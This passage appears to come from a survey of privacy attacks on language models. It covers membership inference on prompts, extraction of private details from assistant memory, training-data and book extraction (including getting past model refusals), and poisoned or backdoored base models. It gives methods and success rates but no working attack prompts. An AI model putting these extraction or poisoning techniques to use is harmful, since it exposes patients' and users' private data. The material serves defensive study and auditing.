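The results from LiRA with eight shadow models conflict with those for prefix tuning. For prefix tuning without DP, Marek and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 when the attacker has a shadow model, and 0.92 to 0.97 when the attacker has only the base model as a reference. Attack strength can't explain the difference, because comparing a text's loss with the base model's is a simpler attack than LiRA, yet it did far better.

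The training task is a more likely cause. The first two experiments trained soft prompts to predict only each record's label. Marek and colleagues trained their prefixes to predict every token in 256-token chunks, so each record had many more chances to affect the prefixes. The prefixes could also store more, with about 130 million trained numbers compared with 76,800 in Wang and colleagues' soft prompts.

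Longer training probably increases leakage but isn't enough by itself to cause much. Wang and colleagues trained for 20 passes over 67,300 reviews and still found little leakage. Wen and colleagues' soft prompts only had to match a four-example prompt, so they may have learned less from their training records than a developer would normally want.

None of these experiments changed the task while keeping the model, prompt and attack the same, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. They do suggest that the clinic's tool for sorting letters by urgency is a much harder target than a tuned prefix that drafts letters.

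### An email service with a prompt for each user

Xie, Dai and colleagues studied prompts tuned to generate free text in *Does Prompt-Tuning Language Model Ensure Privacy?* (2023). They simulated an email service that suggests replies in each user's style. The service counts how often a user's emails contain each of 10,000 common words and short phrases, and a small network turns the counts into a prompt of 20 vectors for GPT-2. All users share this network, which was trained on emails from about 280 people at a defunct company.

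The paper considers two attackers, both with text-only access. One is the target user, who wants to know whether the service trained on their emails. The other is a colleague who has collected some of the target's emails and imitates the target's writing, so that the service generates a similar prompt.

To measure leakage, Xie and colleagues put the rare word "appendage" into 30% of one user's replies, where it made up 20% of the words, and then counted how many of 500 suggested replies contained it. When two users attacked their own accounts, the word appeared in 41% and 35% of the suggestions. These shares rose to 68% and 53% when the attack could also use token probabilities. An attack by a colleague of the target worked better with more of the target's emails. Leakage also increased with the number of training passes.

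These rates are good evidence that one user's vocabulary can reach a colleague through a tuned prompt, but weak evidence that a detail mentioned only once can. A 50-token reply with the planted word would contain it about ten times, and people don't repeat a phone number or a diagnosis that often.

### Differential privacy for soft prompts

Developers can train a soft prompt with DP in the same way as a model's weights. Duan and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on four language tasks. At ε = 8, soft prompts were 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than without DP, a drop similar to LoRA's. In Wang and colleagues' test on film reviews, ε = 8 lowered LiRA's AUC from 0.561 to 0.526. The DP guarantee alone would allow an AUC as high as 0.9997, so most of the protection here comes from how little the soft prompt reveals even without DP.

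The DP guarantee limits what anyone can learn from the finished prompt, but it does not hide the letters from a company that tunes the prompt for the clinic, which requires the letters. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having the company send the clinic a small imitation of its model. The clinic tunes a soft prompt on the imitation and returns only the vectors, and the company uses public text to adapt them to the full model. With Llama-2-7B and ε = 8, this method reached 89.9% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 90.6% for DP tuning directly on the large model and 78.7% with no tuned prompt.

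*DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also keeps the private data local, but it tunes a prompt made of ordinary words on a local model and then uses that prompt on a larger one. Wang and colleagues object that such a prompt can contain words and phrases from the private records, which the company would then see. They also measured only 72.6% accuracy for DP-OPT on film reviews, but they used GPT-2 as the local model, and DP-OPT needs a capable local model to work well.

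### Text-only attacks on in-context examples

Most services don't return the probabilities that these attacks on in-context examples need. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* therefore tests four attacks that use only generated text:

- **Correct answers.** The attacker calls a text a member if the model labels it correctly.
- **Direct questions.** The attacker asks whether the model has seen the text.
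- **Continuation.** The attacker supplies the text's first few words and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the rest.
- **Firmness.** The attacker measures how much contrary evidence it takes before the model gives a wrong label.

The attacker must have the whole candidate text, and two of the attacks also require its correct label. The continuation attack fails if the service returns only answers from a fixed list, but the firmness attack still works.

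Each trial compared one member with one non-member. In five of six tests on LLaMA and Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, the firmness attack had an advantage of nearly 1 when the prompt contained a single example. Direct questions had an advantage of 0.75 on LLaMA for news stories but were close to useless on GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the study. The best attack on GPT-3.5 still had an advantage above 0.6 when the task was to sort questions by type.

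Some of the firmness attack's success may come from labels, since a prompt with one example biases the model towards that example's label. The continuation attack doesn't use labels, so its success is better evidence that the text itself leaks.

Adding examples to the prompt weakened both attacks. With six examples, the advantage on GPT-3.5 was 0.276 for the first and 0.216 for the third. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* suggests that developers might put their most valuable examples in the middle, where models seem to attend less. That would be a weak defence, because a difference of 0.06 over 500 trials could easily be chance and the third example is still detectable.

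Updates to the model didn't reliably help either. Across four versions of GPT-3.5, released between March 2023 and January 2024, the continuation attack became more successful. The firmness attack became less successful at first, but recovered in the last version.

Defences aimed at one attack often failed against the others. An instruction not to mention the examples reduced the success of direct questions on one dataset, but sometimes made the continuation attack more successful. Having a second model rewrite every answer weakened the continuation attack, but can't help when the answer is a single label.

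Replacing the private example with an artificial one, generated under DP, made the continuation attack little better than guessing. The firmness attack still had an advantage of 0.228 even though the artificial example was gibberish, possibly because it kept the original label. Combining all three defences lowered the advantage of a combined attack from 0.59 to 0.11, but a prompt full of gibberish may not be very useful to the clinic.

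### Votes among many prompts

A service can also reduce the influence of any one example by spreading its examples over many prompts and combining the answers. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* tested this with four examples per prompt, combining the answers by averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote. With 16 prompts, the attack's average AUC fell below 0.55 on every task. With 50 prompts, accuracy also improved. On news stories, for example, averaging raised it to 82%, from 73% for a typical single prompt. However, each request requires running the model once per prompt. Using 16 prompts also puts 64 private examples at some risk instead of four, although each is harder to detect. The method has no formal privacy guarantee.

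Duan and colleagues add a privacy guarantee with a method called PromptPATE. They make 200 prompts, each with one private example, and have the model label a public text with each prompt. They count the votes, add random noise and keep the winning label. After labelling up to 500 public texts this way, they choose one as the example for the prompt that users query. The private examples are not in that prompt, so users can send any number of requests without using up more of the privacy budget.

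The table gives accuracies for a GPT-3 model:

| Task | No example | Best private example | PromptPATE | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 76.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 0.178 |
| News topics | 62.0% | 78.2% | 71.7% | 0.248 |
| Types of question | 40.7% | 58.7% | 52.8% | 0.281 |
| DBPedia | 44.2% | 85.6% | 80.3% | 0.194 |

At these values of ε, no membership attack on a single example can have an AUC above 0.57. Such strong privacy does little harm to performance because the 200 prompts usually agree, so changing one private example would rarely change the result. In the fine-tuning benchmark, by contrast, training at ε = 0.1 left every model with a higher loss than the base model.

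PromptPATE needs public texts that resemble the task. When Duan and colleagues used news stories as the public texts for DBPedia, accuracy fell to 74.6%. The privacy guarantee also doesn't protect against the company that runs the model, which receives all 200 private prompts during the voting. These tests only involved choosing among a few labels. Voting on longer output, such as a letter, would be much harder because two prompts would hardly ever produce the same text.

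### Recovering the text of a prompt

The continuation attack comes close to extraction, because many of the model's continuations were nearly identical to the rest of the example. An attacker who can guess the first three words of a clinic letter, such as the recipient's name, might obtain much of the letter. A service can block answers that overlap heavily with its prompt, but *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* points out that attackers can get around such filters.

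The stakes are higher for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which carry out tasks for a user and keep details from earlier conversations in a memory that the model reads as part of its prompt. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who can send messages to such an assistant could recover a private detail from its memory. The 560 test cases involved details such as bank account numbers, phone numbers and addresses.

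The table shows success rates for text-only access, with an older attack, MEXTRA, for comparison:

| Model | SPORE, one attempt | SPORE, five attempts | MEXTRA, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 80.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 93.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 89.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.0% | 62.9% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.0% | 49.1% | 1.1% |

In earlier tests on an assistant built on GPT-4o, up to 87% of MEXTRA's attack prompts extracted every record that the assistant had retrieved from its memory. MEXTRA failed on Claude Opus 4.6, but the newer attack succeeded on the same model. A developer who tests only against published attacks could easily be wrong to conclude that the problem is solved.

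A success in the table means the attacker ends up with at most 20 candidates, one of which is correct. On average, it took about five guesses to find the right one. This is enough for a phone number, which the attacker can check by calling, but less useful for the password to an account that locks after three wrong entries. When Cui and colleagues also let the attacker see the ten most probable tokens at each step, the attack could produce a single answer instead of a list. That answer was correct in 73.4% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 44.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

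The attacker must be able to message an assistant that has the victim's details in its memory. This may be difficult if the assistant runs on the victim's phone and answers only the victim, but it is much easier if one assistant serves all the clinic's patients and keeps their details in a shared memory.

Voting and noise help little here, because an assistant that has to call a patient needs the exact phone number. If a task doesn't depend on the real values, software can disguise them before the model receives the prompt. *Prεεmpt* (2025) does this by transforming the sensitive tokens, with a provable privacy guarantee, and reports that the answers remain useful. The clinic could use this method to summarise letters. For tasks that need the real details, it could give each patient a separate memory, so that one patient's request never brings another patient's details into the prompt.

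## Extraction from open models and from commercial services

An attacker who gets a phone number out of a personal assistant's memory is exploiting text in the prompt, which the model only has to copy. Text from pre-training or fine-tuning is not in the input, so an attacker can recover it only if the model has memorised it, meaning that training stored it in the weights. Researchers define memorisation in several ways, and each definition assumes an attacker with different knowledge. The same model's extraction rate can be seven times as high under one definition as under another.

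### Definitions and the attackers they assume

Exposure, the measure that Marek and colleagues applied to random prefixes, assumes an attacker who knows everything except a short secret. Suppose the clinic adds an invented letter containing a random four-digit door code to its tuning data. The attacker has the rest of the letter and probability access, and ranks all 10,000 possible codes by their probability under the model. If the true code ranks fifth, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(5), or 11.0. Exposure would be 13.3 if the code ranked first and 0 if it ranked last, and each additional point halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the rank as the number of guesses before the attacker reaches the canary. Exposure therefore suits cases where the attacker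 can try codes at a door, but it doesn't measure whether the model would ever output the code in ordinary use.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, define memorisation without a list of candidates. They call a text extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most probable continuation. If the text also occurs in at most k training documents, it is k-eidetic memorised, after "eidetic" or photographic memory. A city's postcode may appear on thousands of training pages, so k is large and completing it is harmless. A patient's phone number that appears on only one web page has k = 1, even if the page repeats it fifty times.

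This definition requires only that a suitable prefix exists, not that an attacker could find it. Read literally, it also covers every possible text, since a prefix can contain the text and an instruction to repeat it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by using only short prefixes.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation by what the attacker knows. A text is extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it word for word. It is discoverably memorised if the model outputs it when a tester supplies the text that precedes it in the training data. Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, and it suits a developer testing its own model or an attacker who already has the start of the text, such as a relative with the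 first page of a letter. It is less informative about an attacker who has none of the text, such as an insurer who has never seen the letter.

The usual test for discoverable memorisation takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it outputs the next 50 exactly. The tester generates text greedily, always taking the most probable next token. This gives the same output every time, so each text either passes or fails.

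Real services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and users can ask more than once. Suppose the clinic's assistant, given the first half of a letter, produces the true second half 1% of the time. Suppose also that at one position a wrong word is slightly more probable than the right one. A greedy test goes wrong at that word every time, and the letter counts as safe. But a user who asks 100 times will get the true text at least once with probability

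1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

and 299 attempts raise this to 95%. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues turn the calculation into a definition. If q is the probability of the true continuation in one attempt, a text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable when

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

The tester doesn't have to generate n outputs, because one pass through the model gives q. In one example, Pythia 12B with greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, then chose a wrong token over the right one, which was the second most probable, and did not return to the correct text. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the whole continuation had a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts to generate it.

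*PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a set of auditing tools, adopts this definition and calls the attacker a regular user who can query the model n times. But this user must also have the true first half of the text and be able to recognise the right answer among n outputs, which is easier for a phone number than for a diagnosis.

| Measure | What the attacker or tester holds | Success |
|---|---|---|
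| Exposure | the surrounding text, the secret's format and token probabilities | the secret ranks near the top of the candidates |
| k-eidetic memorisation | any short prefix that works | the model outputs a text from at most k documents |
| Extractable memorisation | no training data | a prompt makes the model output training text |
| Discoverable memorisation | the true prefix | one output matches |
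| (n, p)-discoverable extraction | the true prefix and n attempts | at least one output matches, with probability p or more |

### How much the definition changes the rate

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues applied both tests to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of them, while the probabilistic test reached 9.04% with enough attempts. For Pythia 12B the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

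The greedy test can also overstate the risk when a service allows only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, the greedy rate is too high for an attacker who wants an even chance of success on each email, unless they have more than 17 attempts per email. For near-certainty, the threshold is 169 attempts. Limiting queries therefore defends against this attacker, although they might get around the limit by using several accounts.

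Models can rank differently by greedy rate than by (n, p) rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower (n, p) rate at every number of attempts. Developers often publish greedy rates when they release a model, and a customer who used them to pick the safer of two models could pick the wrong one.

A model might produce the right text by luck if given hundreds of thousands of attempts. To check, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails that Pythia 2.8B had not trained on. After 500,000 attempts per email, with p set at 0.9, the rate was 0.3% for these emails and 4.4% for the training emails. As in many membership benchmarks, the two sets came from different sources, which weakens the comparison. The unseen emails came from a collection built for spam research, and the training emails came from a company's mailboxes. Still, the difference is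 large, and with few attempts the rate for unseen emails was practically zero.

How much can be extracted also depends on how the text is generated. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of passages that occur once in its training data. The model completed 37.0% of the passages correctly when following a single continuation and 50.6% when keeping two candidate continuations at each step. Keeping more candidates hardly helped. These passages can't be typical, since Nasr and colleagues report that models usually complete only about 1% of their training data in such tests. The entire gain of almost 14 points came from changing the generation method, which an attacker could do with any model whose weights are public.

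### Three games for personal details

Salem and colleagues defined games for extracting whole texts from language models, with and without a particular target. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defines games for extracting only personal details. A clinic, for example, will care whether its model leaks names and addresses, but may not care whether it can reproduce a standard paragraph about aspirin. The attacker has probability access in all of these games.

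| Game | What the attacker is given besides the model | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | the number of different personal details in the training data | list as many of them as possible |
| Reconstruction | a training sentence with its personal details blanked out | fill in one blank |
| Inference | the same sentence, plus a list of candidates that includes the right one | pick the right candidate |

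In the clinic example, the extraction attacker might be an insurer who wants the names of any patients. The reconstruction attacker might be a researcher who received the clinic's letters with the names removed. If this researcher also had a list of the people who visited the clinic that week, they would be an inference attacker.

"Reconstruction" and "inference" have other meanings elsewhere. In Salem and colleagues' reconstruction game, the attacker already has every other record and tries to recover the whole of the missing one, a much stronger starting position than the attacker has here. The inference game here concerns a missing detail in a text that the attacker knows was in the training data, so it has little to do with membership inference.

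Success in the extraction game is recall, the share of the training data's personal details that appear on the attacker's list. The attacker's advantage is recall minus the best recall anyone could achieve without the model. The subtraction matters because a list of common surnames will match some patients of any clinic. Lukas and colleagues describe the extraction attacker as knowing nothing about the data, but in their formal game the attacker knows the training procedure and the distribution the data came from. A proof that a model resists the formal attacker would therefore also cover outsiders who know less.

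To fill in a blank, the attack by Lukas and colleagues generates candidate details with the target model, inserts each one into the sentence, and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. Earlier attacks used only the words before the blank. Using the words after it as well allowed the new attack to reconstruct up to ten times as many details.

### Personal details and whole records from fine-tuned models

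Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and reviews of doctors and other healthcare providers. They then played the extraction game by generating about 4 million tokens from each model with no starting text. They ignored any detail that also turned up in 13 million tokens from the public GPT-2 model. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters:

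| Tuning data | Recall, no DP | Precision, no DP | Recall, ε = 8 | Precision, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 23.0% | 29.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 35.4% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 14.3% | 6.5% | 7.7% |

Without differential privacy, an attacker who knew nothing about the cases recovered almost a quarter of the personal details in the court data, though more than two thirds of the details on the attacker's list were wrong. The attacker can get a more accurate but less complete list by generating less text. After only 500,000 tokens, precision was 50%, because the details that a model generates most readily are the most likely to be real. A detail that occurred twice as often in the data leaked about twice as often.

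Lukas and colleagues conclude that DP greatly reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the remaining leakage is probably real, since DP for single records protects a name less when many records share it. But some may be chance, because a model that has learned what names in European judgments look like will sometimes generate one that occurs in the training set. Recall on the court data under DP was about 3% for every model size. Counting how many generated names occur in judgments that the team held back would correct for chance matches, which removing names that the public GPT-2 produces doesn't do.

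Results on newer models show how much the choice of game matters. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) propose a way to restrict who can query a model's private knowledge and measure what an attacker gets without the restriction. They tuned five models with LoRA for ten passes over 5,000 texts. The table shows results on court judgments. In the inference game, the attacker chose among 50 names, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

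| Model | Extraction recall | Inference accuracy | Inference accuracy, names removed before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 65.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.8% | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.4% | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.6% | 22.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.9% | 52.6% | 7.5% |

An auditor who tested only extraction would have ranked Gemma the safest of the five models, but it was the most vulnerable in the inference game. The last column is a better baseline than 2%, because even a model tuned on text without the names can use the context to exclude some candidates, such as names of the wrong nationality. Most of the accuracy remains after subtracting this baseline, and that remainder is leakage from tuning.

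Shaaban and Elmahallawy describe an attacker who sees only the model's text output, but their inference attack compares the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates. An insurer with a patient's login therefore could not run it directly.

Removing personal details from the tuning data protects against extraction better than against membership inference. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, it cut extraction recall from 4.0% to 0.2%, but lowered the AUC of a membership attack only from 0.69 to 0.63, because the rest of each document was still in the data. Tuning with differential privacy at ε of about 8 reduced membership inference to chance.

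Attackers can also recover long stretches of tuning text. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* summarises tests on models tuned on only 1,000 passages. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the attacker generated 20 continuations and kept the one whose probability tuning had raised most over the base model's. With Llama-7B, leakage rose sharply with each extra epoch of tuning. The chosen continuation exactly matched the true next 50 tokens for one passage in seven after two epochs, half after three, and nine in ten after four.

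SAFR AI also tested prompts of only two tokens, about as much as a patient's name at the top of a record. After two epochs, two of the models assigned the true next 25 tokens a probability above 10% for nearly 30% of the passages. At a probability of 10%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. The developer chose the base model freely in these tests, but someone who tampers with a base model before the clinic tunes it can make extraction even easier.

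### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Pre-trained models are harder targets because any one text has little influence on them. But a model can memorise a few texts completely even when its average loss is only slightly lower on training text than on new text. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on training text. When Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked it, many experts believed that a large model trained on deduplicated text would memorise almost nothing.

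The attacker in this experiment had probability access but none of the training data. The team generated a large amount of text and picked out passages that were unusually probable under GPT-2 compared with a reference, such as another model. This combines extraction with membership inference. They selected 1,800 passages using 18 versions of the attack, and GPT-2's creators helped them check these against the training data. More than 600 were exact copies. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

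With the best version of the attack, 67% of the selected passages were training text. This figure is the attack's precision, not the share of the training data that leaked. Nasr and colleagues put the verified total at about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, and suspected that manual checking limited this total.

They therefore automated the check by generating a billion tokens from each of nine open models, prompted with short snippets of Wikipedia, and searching the models' published training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. The number of different 50-token sequences recovered ranged from about 365,000 for GPT-Neo 1.3B to 2.9 million for a 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model. These results showed that earlier attacks had extracted far more text than anyone had been able to confirm.

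When a model's training data was secret, Nasr and colleagues checked its output against 9 terabytes of public web text. Memorised text made up 0.03% of the output from the smallest OPT model and 0.79% from LLaMA 65B. The highest rate was 0.85%, for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a commercial OpenAI model that continues a user's text.

OpenAI had trained the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT to converse instead of continuing text. It looked far safer at first because only 0.02% of its output matched the web collection. The team then found a kind of prompt that made the model stop responding conversationally, and the rate rose 150-fold. With text-only access, they extracted more than 10,000 different training sequences for $200. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones.

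The attack worked only on that model, and Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. It remains important for testing because it showed that conversational training had made the memorised text harder to reach without removing it from the weights. Newer attacks on open models lead to the same conclusion. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reports extraction rates of up to 22.2% for Llama 2 70B and 18.8% for a conversational version of Llama 3, achieved without any knowledge of the training data.

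### Books from four commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether they could extract whole books from commercial services. They had text-only access through the companies' paid developer interfaces. They gave the model the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If it did so correctly, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text.

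They measured recall as the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in the right order, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 matching words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the results were:

| Model | Recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
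| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to overcome these refusals.

Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly report the run that extracted the most, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% partly measures how persistently it refused. The researchers recovered more when they gave it the first sentence of each chapter. Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words.

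Harry Potter was also exceptional. The team tried thirteen books, most of them chosen because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have heavily memorised them, but recall was 10% or less in most experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. For one of the thirteen books, extraction failed at the first step with all four models.

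As a control, the researchers used a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening. This is reassuring, but the control covered only one book. Because the models failed at this first step, it also didn't test whether the long continuation could produce false matches. The requirement for 100 matching words is a better safeguard against false matches.

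The companies may have changed their services since. The team notified all four in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the services when the team checked again in December. The results don't show how models released later would behave.

### Why a long match is evidence of membership

An outsider who relies on a membership score can't measure how often the score flags text that the model never trained on. A long verbatim match largely avoids this problem, because almost any model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage it never trained on.

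Suppose a model could correctly guess each token of a letter it had not trained on with a probability of 0.5, which is generous for ordinary prose. It would produce a given run of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. But if each token has a probability of 0.9, as could easily be true of an alphabetical list of countries, the chance is about one in 200. A long match is therefore not enough to show memorization, and Nasr and colleagues also exclude repetitive text and lists of numbers.

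They chose the 50-token threshold by comparing recent news articles with an older training collection. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe. Ahmed and colleagues used a higher threshold of 100 words, and many of their matches were thousands of words long.

A match between a model's output and a known text proves less if the attacker supplied most of the text in the prompt, and it doesn't show which copy of a book the model learned from. Which copy it was matters less to a patient. If a clinic's letter about the patient has never been public, a long match means that the clinic's data reached the model somehow.

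### Why a failed attempt proves little

Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT on memorised text that they had just extracted from it. They gave it the 1,000 longest passages, each without its last 50 tokens, and it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. An auditor who used this standard test would have missed almost all of the memorised text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a less conversational version of the model, completed 75% of the same passages, so an auditor with access to it would have found most of the memorised text.

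Attacks on open models also miss much of what the models have memorised. GPT-Neo 6B could complete 5,010 passages in a sample of text from the Pile when given the true prefix. An attack without the training data recovered only 1,799 of these, or 36%, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. The attack also recovered 618 passages that the model had failed to complete from the true prefix. Discoverable memorisation, which counts only the passages a model completes from the true prefix, is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker can extract, although it is sometimes treated as one.

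A failed extraction is even weaker evidence that a text wasn't in the training data. In the experiments on random halves of a web collection, the texts easiest to identify as training data were no easier to extract than others.

### Shares of output and shares of a corpus

None of these attacks measures what fraction of its training corpus a model has memorised, although people often read the results that way. For example, SAFR AI cites Nasr and colleagues as showing that open models have memorised 0.16% to 1.44% of their pre-training data, but those figures are the share of the models' output that matched training text. A model that output the same software licence a thousand times would have a high rate while revealing almost none of its training data.

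Counting different passages avoids this problem, but the count depends on how much text the attacker generates. At first, Pythia 1.4B produced more unique training text than GPT-Neo 6B. With many more queries, Pythia began to repeat itself, and it became clear that GPT-Neo 6B had memorised more. Statistical estimates of the total can also be far too low. From the first billion tokens, Nasr and colleagues estimated that GPT-Neo 6B had memorised at least 3.6 million sequences. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million.

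When the training data is secret, an attacker can also extract some of it without recognising it. Of 494 sampled ChatGPT outputs, 70 appeared in the 9-terabyte collection, but a manual web search found 150.

Someone with the whole training corpus could estimate its extraction rate by drawing texts at random and testing the model with each text's true prefix. That rate would apply only to an attacker who has the prefixes, and for commercial models only the developer can run the test. The tests on books can't give a rate for the corpus because the researchers picked titles they expected the models to know.

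### Extraction in court

Courts have considered extraction mainly in copyright cases. In the United States, developers argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception to the owner's exclusive rights, partly because the model turns the works into something new. That argument is weaker when a model outputs the works themselves.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the two US judgments of June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training can be fair use, with limitations. Both judgments noted that the plaintiffs had not produced convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their works. The courts therefore didn't find extraction impossible or irrelevant. A later plaintiff with results like those for Harry Potter would be in a different position, but the results would have to show extraction of that plaintiff's book from the defendant's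 model.

The effort involved may also affect the legal outcome, because a book that appears after a simple request is better evidence against a developer than one that appears only after someone has overcome the model's refusals. Recall may also miss text that matters legally. All four commercial models often produced new text that reused a book's characters and plot. This text doesn't count as extraction, but copyright isn't limited to near-verbatim copying.

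A German court went further in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a music rights society, and found that both the extracted text and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. As of January 2026, the ruling was under appeal. If it stands, a developer could not solve the problem just by filtering the model's output, because the copy in the weights would remain.

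## Attackers who take part in training

Extraction recovers only what a model retains from training. An attacker who supplies part of the training material can influence what the model retains and can also plant behaviour the developer never wanted. Few developers produce all their training material themselves, so most models have several outside suppliers.

### Who can write what

| Role | What they can write | Example for the clinic |
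|---|---|---|
| Web author | pages that a crawler may collect for pre-training | anyone with a medical website |
| Contributor | some of the tuning data | a contractor who supplies letters |
| Publisher | the base model's weights, and sometimes the code that comes with them | whoever uploaded the model that the clinic downloads |
| Tuning service | anything in the adaptation | a vendor, or one of its employees |
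| Prompt supplier | some of the in-context examples | a colleague who provides sample letters |

The security game of Villa and colleagues has separate settings for whether the attacker can insert data during training and while the model is in use. The training setting doesn't distinguish a web author from a contractor, although their chances of success differ.

Web authors have the least control, because they can't make a developer collect their pages or stop a filter from removing them, but they can write a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pre-training collection.

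A publisher controls every weight, but the attack works only if the clinic chooses the publisher's model. Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest sharing site, and a developer could choose a malicious one by accident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PreCurious* that a developer might mistype a model's name or install a fake package that looks like a newer version of a real one.

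A tuning service already has the client's training data, so it does not need a privacy attack to get it, but it could still plant a backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee who adds poisoned examples before training and deletes them afterwards, so the client cannot find them by inspecting the data.

### Membership inference with a prepared base model

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, set out two membership games. One is the standard game, in which the attacker has no role until the model is finished. In the other, the attacker moves first:

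1. The attacker chooses a set of target texts, alters a base model and gives it to the challenger.
2. The challenger fine-tunes that model on a random selection of texts.
3. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, it picks a target text that it used for tuning, and on tails, one that it didn't use.
4. The attacker queries the tuned model with probability access and guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker never touches the tuning data or sees the tuned weights, but must have the target texts before publishing the base model. The insurer would need its copy of the cardiologist's letter before releasing its model, and would then have to wait for the clinic to adopt it. The insurer would also need similar text to keep the altered model useful.

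Before tuning, the alteration gives the target texts an abnormal loss, which for language models is abnormally low. Tuning on a target text keeps its loss low, while the model gradually forgets the targets that the clinic didn't use. Because the attacker treats all the targets alike, any difference between the two groups must come from the tuning.

The table shows true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two GPT-Neo experiments added each set of personal details to the tuning data ten times.

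| Model and inserted details | Ordinary base model | Prepared base model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, simple invented contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, more varied personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4% | 93.3% |

If 1% of candidates were members, the improvement in the middle row would raise precision from about 5% to 47%. The attack also exposed untargeted texts of the same kind, with a TPR of 66%.

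These models are very small, but Wen, Marchyok and colleagues also found clear gains on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The attack may not work on ordinary text. Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it on Llama-2-7B with news abstracts in *Forget to Flourish* and got a TPR of 9.6%, compared with 8.2% for raw loss on a model tuned from an ordinary base. The loss had fallen almost as much on unused abstracts as on used ones. Their own method of preparing the base model, which also requires the candidate texts in advance, reached 24%.

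### Why a prepared start leaves a larger trace

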